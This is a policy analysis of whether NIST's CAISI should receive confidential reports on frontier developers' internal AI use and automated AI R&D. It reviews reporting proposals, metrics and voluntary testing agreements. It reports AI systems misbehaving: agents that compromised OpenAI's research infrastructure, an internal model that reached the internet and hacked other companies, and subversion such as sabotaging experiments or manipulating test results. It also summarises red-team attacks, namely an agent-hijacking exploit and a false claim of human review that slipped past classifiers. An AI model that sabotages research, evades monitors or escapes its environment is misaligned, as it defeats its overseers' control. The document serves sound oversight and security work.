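# NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a recipient of confidential frontier AI reports

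## What CAISI is and what receiving these reports would involve

If the companies that train the most capable AI models must tell the US government how much of their research AI now does, one question is whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should receive these reports. CAISI is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Its staff test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, under voluntary agreements with the developers. MeriTalk reported that they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

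Receiving confidential reports would differ from testing models. A tester runs a model and records what it does, while someone reading a report relies mainly on the developer's own description of what happens inside the company and has to decide whether to believe it and whom to tell. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would give a federal body the job of receiving these reports. CAISI is an obvious candidate, if only because it is already the government's main point of contact with the industry.

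### History and place in government

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on November 1, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The Department of Commerce set it up through NIST at President Biden's direction. Its early assignments were to write standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, write others for authenticating content made with AI, and set up test environments where researchers could study new risks. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

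On June 3, 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's duties, mainly voluntary standards, tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That view fits the testing work better than the full list of duties, which also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

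In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed because President Trump's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists letters, websites, reports and policy documents among the materials agencies must reword; older rules, contracts and grants are exempt. For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so the office's name does not refer to "superintelligence" as AI researchers commonly use the word, for systems far beyond human ability.

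The office was probably renamed in the two weeks after the order, but the exact day is uncertain. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, had its present title by September 30, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the office's new name on October 12.

On paper, little else changed. NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties that Commerce listed in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible difference is that CAISI now works with "NIST staff" on standards, where the earlier text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and that may be only an edit. Existing work also continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test released in October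 2026 under a research agreement between the office and Scale AI. They announced the agreement in February 2025, so it has outlasted both renamings. A more consequential change that autumn concerned supervision. Reuters reported that the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House.

None of the six duties refers to what developers do with AI inside their own companies. The closest duty concerns model testing, under which CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

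CAISI is formally part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department under Secretary Lutnick. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISI an independent division of the department, but it is less separate than that suggests, because NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head since July 2026, when the previous director resigned (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST publishes standards and guidelines that companies may adopt or ignore, and it is not a regulator. The department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and can punish companies that break them. Commerce said in 2025 that CAISI would work with BIS regularly, but the two are separate organizations with very different powers.

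Presidents and Commerce Secretaries made each of these changes without a new law. A developer deciding how much to confide in CAISI therefore has to consider who might run it in three years, and for what purpose.

### Research behind closed doors

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the model's public release and sometimes without one. After training ends or nears its end, the developer spends weeks or months testing the model, adding safeguards and preparing to sell it. The company's staff can already use the model during that time. They can also keep using models that the company never sells, perhaps because they cost too much to run or because the company thinks them too dangerous to release.

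Much of AI developers' work is software work, which AI models are good at, so one natural use for an internal model is to help build the next one. Staff may ask it to write or correct code. They may also set it up as an agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a search engine, and have it run experiments, produce training data or monitor a training run for faults. Using AI systems to do research and engineering that improves AI systems is called automated AI R&D. It ranges from an engineer accepting suggested lines of code to agents choosing, running and interpreting experiments while people check in from time to time.

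Governments have a reason to care which end a company is near. If AI makes research faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models can speed up research again. Whether that loop keeps accelerating or runs into limits, such as a shortage of computer chips or good ideas, is disputed. But if the loop began to run quickly inside a company, its internal models could soon be well ahead of its released products, and officials who looked only at those products would have outdated information. Governments also have reason to worry about control. An agent that does AI research needs access to training code and large amounts of computing power, and possibly to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Errors in that work, or deliberate sabotage by a model whose aims differ from its developer's, could pass into later models before anyone outside the company had seen the first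 one.

Released products reveal very little about how much of the research behind them was done by AI. Suppose two developers release equally good models. At one, a few hundred researchers designed the training methods and used AI to tidy their code, while at the other, AI agents proposed and ran most of the experiments and the staff read summaries. Neither a customer nor a government tester could tell from the models which company was which. For example, Scale AI's DualChem test uses 600 questions to measure how far a model would help a user with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The score does not depend on whether people or AI did the research behind the model.

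ABC News compares CAISI's work with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is useful here mostly because it shows a difference in access. Anyone can buy the cars that crash testers need, but AI systems deployed only inside a company are not for sale.

Testing before release closes part of this gap, because government staff then see a model earlier. They can establish that the model is capable of doing research, but they don't learn how many copies of it the developer runs, what permissions those copies have, or how often a person checks their work. Outsiders can also look at technical papers, job advertisements and remarks by executives, but companies choose what to publish and have commercial reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to hide it. More reliable information has to come from someone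 inside the company. An internal research report would be a formal way to provide it, in which the developer confidentially describes its internal deployment and automated AI R&D to the government.

### What any recipient must be able to do

The recipient is the government body that reads, stores and acts on such reports. Any recipient must be able to obtain the reports, understand them, keep them secret, pass on or act on the information in them, and maintain the trust of both developers and the public. These five abilities are the criteria for assessing CAISI in the following sections.

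Under a voluntary scheme, the developer with the most worrying facts to report has the strongest reason not to take part. A legal duty with penalties addresses outright refusal, but a company can still comply by sending two pages of generalities. The recipient therefore needs to know which companies owe a report, decide what questions they must answer, and ask for more when an answer is thin. It also needs a way to check the answers, such as inspections, outside auditors, or protected conversations with employees. The timing of reports also matters, because an annual report could miss a change that took place in a few weeks.

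The recipient then has to interpret the reports. Suppose a developer reports that AI does 80 percent of its research work, meaning 80 percent of the time a project used to take. If AI does that portion ten times faster and the rest goes at the old pace, a project that took 100 days now takes 28 (8 for the automated portion and 20 for everything else), so research is about three and a half times as fast. Even if AI did its portion instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which limits the speedup to a factor of five. But if the 80 percent is a share of lines of code, research could be barely faster, provided that writing code never limited the project's pace. A reader without research experience might take the two reports to mean the same thing. Someone who has worked on training models would ask what the company counted, what still limits the pace, and why last quarter's number was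 different. The recipient also has to compare companies that define their measures differently, which requires working out how the measures relate and recognizing when one is flattering.

Developers can be candid only if their reports stay secret, and the reports would be worth stealing. A full account might describe research methods that a competitor could copy, the computing power behind them, and weaknesses in the developer's security. Hackers could steal the reports, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) could require the government to release them to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. The people best able to understand the reports are also the ones AI companies most want to hire, and a reader who leaves for a competitor could bring along what they remember. Classifying the reports or limiting them to a handful of readers would reduce these risks, but it would also make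 it harder to find qualified readers and to warn anyone else.

Suppose a report shows that a developer has handed most of its research to agents that its staff barely supervise. The recipient could ask questions, or ask the company to slow down. If the company declined, the recipient would have to take the matter to officials with more authority, perhaps in the intelligence agencies, the White House or BIS, and in some form to Congress. The recipient doesn't need regulatory powers of its own, but it needs a reliable route to people who have them, and rules about what it may share with them. Those routes are changing. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes a new group that will coordinate federal AI policy and report to the president and his chief of staff. Its four leaders come from the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission,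 the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

Developers and the public want different assurances from the recipient. A developer will write frankly if it expects that competitors will never see the report and that officials will not penalize it for an honest admission. Otherwise its lawyers will draft the report and leave things out. The public cannot read the reports, so it must trust that the recipient reads them carefully and would raise an alarm even if that embarrassed a powerful company or the president. A recipient that had spent years building good relations with developers might get fuller reports from them, but outsiders might reasonably wonder whether it would ever use a report against a developer.

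## What developers would report about their internal AI research

California already collects a limited version of an internal research report. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, large developers of frontier models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, and both laws leave developers to decide most of what goes into these reports.

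Neither law requires a company to disclose how much of its research AI does. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). A state official who reads one of these summaries may learn that a company considers its internal risks low without learning whether AI agents ran a tenth of its experiments or nearly all of them.

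European rules come somewhat closer. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop and evaluate other models. However, the EU's AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use. In 2024, the US government privately collected some information about frontier AI development under the Defense Production Act, but it never finalized the rule that would have required regular reporting.

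Someone with general knowledge of AI safety can understand a California summary, which probably contains little worth stealing. Readers of a full report on automated AI R&D would need more expertise and better security, and how much more depends on what developers must include.

### A dispute that better data could narrow

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues interpret the letter as resting partly on a claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D. They find some empirical evidence of rapid progress toward this, but much less evidence about how much it speeds up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that capabilities are improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs independent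 benchmarks, saw no recent speedup in its data as of August 2026.

In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the results of an expert workshop on automating AI research. Fist and colleagues cite it when they observe that models have broadly taken over more research tasks from people with each recent release. It is much less clear whether the tasks left to people will slow the whole process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the same workshop for the possibility that setting the direction of research remains such a bottleneck. Companies might then keep their research staff, or even hire more, while AI did a growing share of the other work.

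Company data could narrow this dispute but might not settle it. Suppose AI did nine of ten kinds of research task, but overall progress depended on how fast people did the tenth. Nearly every measure of automation would be high, yet progress would be no faster than before. If AI then took over the tenth, progress could speed up sharply while the measures barely changed. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own metrics, and add that many of these metrics show automation only after it has happened.

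It therefore seems sensible to have developers describe, in ordinary prose, what their researchers still have to do themselves and where backlogs form. Only a reader who has done this kind of research could judge whether the description is plausible. The description would also need good protection, because competitors would like to know where the company is stuck.

### Quarterly filings and sudden changes

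Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal reporting system in its August 2026 paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposal adapts two forms that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission: the 10-Q, a quarterly financial report, and the 8-K, a notice of a major event. Developers would report on their automated AI R&D every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material shift.

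The duty would apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI expects this to cover only a handful of companies. It concedes that computing power is an imperfect stand-in for capability, since better methods may let smaller training runs match today's frontier models. This weakness matters especially here because automated research might produce such methods. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities, with CAISI's technical help.

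ARI proposes that Congress set four broad categories of disclosure and leave the measurement rules to the regulator. It names only one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The main figures in every category would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's labor the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. This preference is reasonable because computing jobs leave records, while estimating hours saved requires guessing what would have happened without the AI.

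Even the compute share involves judgment. If an engineer gives an agent a two-line instruction and it runs 40 experiments overnight, a company could count those experiments as autonomous or as the engineer's own. To check the company's count, a reader would have to know how companies schedule and label jobs on their computing clusters. The figures would also need strong protection because they indicate a company's resources and priorities.

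Each filing would also describe human review of AI output. ARI's test of meaningful oversight covers whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research process. It also covers whether the output comes slowly enough for a supervisor to check each action substantively, whether that supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and whether the review rules keep people in real control of autonomous decisions. Developers would also report review rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

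A review rate can mislead readers who do not know the workload. Suppose 20 engineers review 5 percent of the code changes that agents make. At 10,000 changes a week, each engineer checks 25 and can spend about an hour and a half on each. At 100,000 changes a week, the rate is still 5 percent, but each engineer must check 250 and has less than ten minutes for each. There is also some tension within ARI's design, because a company that samples 5 percent of its agents' work is hardly verifying each action, and a strict regulator could therefore fail almost every company. An experienced software engineer who could see sample records and question the staff could probably distinguish real review from perfunctory approval. ARI considers this category less commercially sensitive than the others and would require public summaries of it.

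Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the speed of the filings matters. Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. A report on the first quarter might well have reached the government after the announcement. A material-change filing could have arrived in early March, but only if a much stronger model counts as a shift in automation. ARI does not define "material". A loose definition would give the recipient a filing for every new tool, while companies could usually decide under a strict one that no filing was needed.

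### Which measures are most useful

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate most of them by how hard they are to collect and how sensitive they are. They recommend four as candidates for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

One of the four metrics is how a company divides its computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference (running models for its own staff and agents). If internal inference grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research, since ordinary business growth would raise both. Companies already track their computing closely, so the main difficulty is agreeing on categories. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's sensitivity as high. Interpreting the figures requires roughly the knowledge of someone who has managed a large computing cluster.

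Another is the capital share of R&D spending, defined as

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100.

A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. This share tends to rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises for other reasons. If the same company doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, its share rises to 86 percent ($12 billion out of $14 billion), even if AI has taken over no tasks from people. The capital share is therefore much more useful alongside the distribution of compute, which would show where the extra money went. An accountant could verify the capital share, and it is only moderately sensitive.

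The remaining two are harder to collect and probably more revealing. For each high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model, the company would survey the people involved. It would ask whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change, and what oversight, if any, people exercised over it. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. The reader should therefore be someone like an experienced inspector, who knows how such companies make decisions and can tell when a form describes the official procedure instead of the real one. The answers would also reveal the company's strategy, so they need strong security.

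A log of subversion incidents would record each time an AI system tried to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden flaw in code or manipulating test results. Chan and colleagues want each entry to include what the system attempted, what task it had, how staff detected the attempt, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether the behavior seemed goal-directed or just a misunderstanding. A rise from three incidents to 30 might mean that the models had become less trustworthy or that the company had improved its monitoring, and a company that reports none may not be looking for them. Specialists in AI alignment and computer security would have to interpret the log and guard it carefully, since it could describe weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed.

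Developers could also usefully list what their AI systems may do without human approval. Most companies that use agents must already decide which of them can change production code or start a training run, so writing the rules down is fairly easy. But actual practice can depart from the rules, and a person who approves every request within seconds provides little oversight. Reports of defects in AI-produced work, broken down by how much review the work received, would help show whether oversight has weakened in these ways.

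Companies would collect nearly all of these data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that some would understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations corroborate the results or run the surveys. Differences in definitions may be the larger practical problem, at least at first.

### Risk reports and the insider annex

Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead propose an internal-use risk report built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the company can use a model internally at acceptable risk. Under their standard, internal use should not pose meaningfully more risk than AI systems and other tools already available to the public.

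The argument has to address AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative and, separately, employees or contractors who misuse or steal them. For both, the company assesses means, motive and opportunity. An AI system's means are its capabilities, including the ability to act without detection. Evidence about motive might come from tests that give the model an apparently unmonitored chance to act against its developer. Opportunity depends on the system's permissions and how well the monitoring works. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to stop working as models improve, and think arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run.

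Some of the evidence, such as how much compute goes to experiments designed by people and by AI, overlaps with the metrics above. But a reader of the safety case also has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, which is closer to reviewing a scientific paper than to checking accounts. The guide makes this easier by having companies present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out.

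A company would write a new report when it began to use a riskier system than any it had released and the change undermined its earlier safety case, or when it had a serious, unforeseen incident. It would have 14 days to do so, and quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up. The deadline is much longer than ARI's four business days, but working out whether a new model is safe takes longer than counting computing jobs.

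Delaney and colleagues consider most of the material on AI misbehavior suitable for a public summary, with redactions. They would put the material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex. The annex would cover how the company vets staff for high-risk jobs, how it spots suspicious behavior, roughly how many people can access the model's weights, and how many can use versions with fewer safety filters. A malicious employee, or a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit, could use those details to plan a theft. Specialists in personnel security and counterintelligence would be the best readers for the annex, and they are rarely machine-learning researchers. It might make sense to have a separate team read the annex and to let very few people see both it and the rest of the report.

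In the guide, Delaney and colleagues also want companies to consider, when deciding what to redact, that a misbehaving AI system might get access to the published information. A description of what a company's monitors miss would help a model evade them. The same caution would apply to a government office that used AI tools to summarize the filings.

### Publishing the information or keeping it confidential

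IFP would make much more of this public. Fist and colleagues sort the useful information into five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them; AI's ability to do research tasks; each company's actual automation of research; risk management and incidents; and companies' documents on how their models should behave. They generally favor publication but accept that some especially sensitive information should go only to the government.

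Fist and colleagues argue that outside experts could use the data to model where AI R&D is heading, which would improve both government policy and safety research. Publication would also restore an older norm. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. Fist and colleagues think that leading companies in the US and China already understand most general technical trends, so publishing them would reveal little. For data about individual companies, they argue that the public interest is great enough to outweigh commercial sensitivity.

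The second argument is weaker than the first. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive and suggest sharing such data with only a limited group. Much depends on who would read the confidential reports. If the government office had a few dozen excellent analysts, they could learn details that no company would willingly publish. But if it had only three overworked analysts, publishing even rough figures might produce better analysis, because hundreds of outside researchers could work on them and point out mistakes.

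However, IFP does not want the law to require companies to publish the metrics. It would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behavior. Companies would release the rest voluntarily, under pressure from their own employees and industry bodies, so a company with something to hide could stay silent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* called for a stricter rule that would require OpenAI and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

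ARI's compromise is to keep the filings confidential, publish summaries about safety and oversight, and have the government issue periodic reports on the industry as a whole. The government would need to be careful with industry-wide figures because so few companies are involved. If five developers report and the government publishes their average, each can use its own number to work out the average of the other four. The government would reveal less by publishing ranges or by waiting several months.

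On balance, a mixed system looks best. Developers would have to file detailed data confidentially and publish a smaller set of figures based on a common definition. Officials could check the published figures against the confidential data, and outside experts could notice when the officials' conclusions seemed wrong.

### A trial filing for OpenAI

OpenAI has published enough about itself to show how much of a filing public figures could fill. It followed its September report with another of the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The table shows where these figures and the September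 ones would go in a filing that combines the designs above.

| Field | What OpenAI has published | What a confidential filing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Success at research tasks | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided in October (23% in March); 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks (13% in March) | Number and kinds of tasks; how staff chose them; sample records |
| Amount of agent work | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August; more than $600 a day for the median researcher | Total compute by activity; share that goes to autonomous work |
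| Human review | At least one intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks earlier in 2026 | Share of outputs that a person checks; reviewers' workload; later defects |
| Authority | People still set priorities; high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output | Permission lists; AI's part in launching training runs and releasing models |
| Incidents | Temporary shutdown of a training service in July; two-week pause in some training | Log of all subversion attempts, including blocked ones |
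| Staff access | No section on this in either report | Number of people who can reach model weights or less restricted versions |

The November report also covers how researchers spend their time, what they think of the tools, and how agent use compares with labor costs. The public record therefore includes fairly detailed information about how much OpenAI's staff use AI and how well it performs, but less about what the agents may do without permission and how closely people check them.

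The 46 percent figure is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not the share of research that AI does. Suppose staff had 1,000 tasks of this length and gave agents 500. At a 46 percent success rate, agents would finish 230, or 23 percent of the total. The success rate can also fall while automation grows. If staff gave agents 800 tasks the next quarter and the rate fell to 40 percent, agents would finish 320, over a third more than before.

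The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. EconoTimes gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. If agents did the two tasks equally often, their average would be 52 percent. If three quarters of the work were monitoring, it would be about 66 percent, even if the agents had not improved. To tell better agents from easier assignments, a reader needs the number of tasks in each category. The reader should also check a sample by hand, because OpenAI used AI to classify outcomes in its September analysis and left out the uncertain cases. These checks require research experience and some statistics. The rates are already public and need no protection, but the underlying records could contain unpublished research ideas.

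The usage figures show 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so agents accounted for about three quarters of all hours worked, but an agent can run for eight hours and accomplish very little. Spending also varies enormously between people. In August the top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 of AI a day at customer prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the November report's highest bills at up to $23,000. A median would miss a small team that had automated most of its work, which may be the team a government reader most wants to know about.

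Published figures can also reveal more than they seem to. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. It reported that computing power for Astra-class models, within one set of training workloads, fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A competitor can work out from those three numbers that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra, which had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total. OpenAI may not have minded, but a company's lawyers would check what competitors could calculate before agreeing to publish quarterly data.

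The summer's events would also have tested the deadlines. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. ARI's material-change filing covers gains in automation, so the shutdown would probably have fallen under its separate duty to report safety incidents promptly. On Delaney and colleagues' timetable, a full update would have been due by August 3 if the incident had significantly undermined the company's safety case. OpenAI's data on the resulting fall in training came out on September 6, 48 days after the shutdown. A government reader with this data in early August could have asked how the idle computing power was being used while the new restrictions were still being developed.

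## The voluntary testing agreements and what they let CAISI see

CAISI's main source of confidential information about frontier models is its voluntary testing agreements with developers. Unless Congress creates a separate reporting duty, internal research reports would probably have to reach CAISI through such agreements too. The agreements have produced useful security work, but the published descriptions cover only model testing, not how developers use those models in their own research.

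### From two developers to five

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to access its "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without penalty.

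Both partnerships outlasted the Biden administration, but on new terms. In May 2026 a spokesperson said they were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the renegotiation to Secretary Lutnick's directives for CAISI and the president's AI Action Plan, but does not describe what changed.

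NIST's 2024 announcement is mostly about safety, while its 2026 announcement is about national security and never uses the word "safety". The 2026 announcement also says the agreements should help officials understand international competition in AI. The change in emphasis could matter for internal research reports. A hacking test fits easily under national security, but a company's gradual loss of oversight over its own research agents fits only if officials read the term broadly.

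The same announcement, on May 5, 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. Their agreements may differ. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions testing the company's frontier models but gives more space to joint research into testing methods. Microsoft and NIST are to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, in which testers look for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a system.

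### How a test works

A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block its answers, can hide what the model is able to do. For example, a model that refuses 90 of 100 questions about building a weapon and answers the other ten correctly would score 10 percent. Without safeguards, the same model might answer 70 correctly, and that score would better indicate what someone could learn from the model after stealing it or finding a way around its protections.

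Under the agreements, CAISI's staff test models' abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which is necessary when the correct answers are secret. For example, officials could not use an ordinary office computer to check whether a model had worked out a classified detail of a nuclear weapon.

Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. This is an advantage for a possible recipient of internal research reports, since CAISI already knows whom to ask about a risk outside its expertise. But the group exists to help with tests, and NIST's announcement does not explain which members may see a company's information or how a worrying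 result would get from the experts to officials who could act on it. Coordination may also be worse than the taskforce suggests. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies two months after the announcement.

CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. CAISI can test the model again after release, when outside attackers have had time to find new methods and the developer may have changed its safeguards.

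CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, an average of about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements. NIST did not break the total down by company, length, or whether the work came before or after release. Several evaluations could concern versions of a single model. The total is good evidence that developers use the channel regularly, but it does not show how closely CAISI has examined any one developer.

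### Security flaws that testers found

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand the design. They later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would make the flaws useless to an attacker.

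They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

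Anthropic let CAISI and the UK institute attack several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in one test a false claim of human review got past the classifiers. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic restructured its defenses instead of patching the one weakness. Anthropic does not separate CAISI's discoveries from those of the UK institute.

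The companies that gave these accounts had reason to present the work favorably, and they probably would have left out any flaw that nobody fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's research and evaluations led to the improvements, but NIST also had an interest in the partnership looking good. Still, the ChatGPT Agent account is specific enough to show that CAISI's staff can find serious problems that a developer missed, and that a developer will trust them to keep a dangerous flaw secret while it prepares a fix.

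Besides models, developers have given testers material on their safeguards. Anthropic gave its government testers details of how its safeguards were built, records of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to its classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI does not report giving CAISI the same access. All of this material was meant to help testers attack the safeguards. Neither company mentions giving testers records of how much of its research is done by AI or who checks the results.

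### What is public about the terms

Neither NIST nor the five developers appear to have published the text of any agreement. The announcements leave out how long before release a developer must provide a model, who decides which models are "major", and whether a company can veto a test. They also omit how long CAISI keeps what it receives and which other agencies may receive it. NIST does not identify any of the five agreements as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and a company. A CRADA would provide separate legal protection for some of the company's information.

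The confidential text of the agreements may cover more than the announcements do. NIST writes that the 2026 agreements support "information-sharing" and "other research", and either phrase is broad enough to include accounts of a company's internal research. CAISI might therefore already be receiving such accounts, but it seems more likely that it is not, because both sides like to advertise their cooperation and neither has mentioned this. Anthropic names CAISI among its outside evaluators in its list of voluntary commitments, but when it describes its research on risks such as autonomous AI R&D, it mentions sharing some of the findings on its own blogs.

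More recent voluntary arrangements are no easier to examine. In early August 2026 the administration finalized the tests of models' hacking abilities that President Trump had ordered in June. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing". As of November, ABC News reported, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

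Whitford found that technology companies and policy groups were also worried about how little the government had disclosed about its part in releasing frontier models. CAISI still publishes guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI increases people's abilities, which it opened for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning whether CAISI has ever asked a developer about its internal research, or what answer it got.

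### Using a test to check a report

Testing could help CAISI check an internal research report, though it could not replace one. Suppose a developer reports that its agents complete half of the four-hour research tasks its staff give them. CAISI could try the same model on 100 tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the model completed 45, the developer's figure would look plausible, but if it completed only 10, CAISI would have good reason to ask how the developer chose and counted its tasks.

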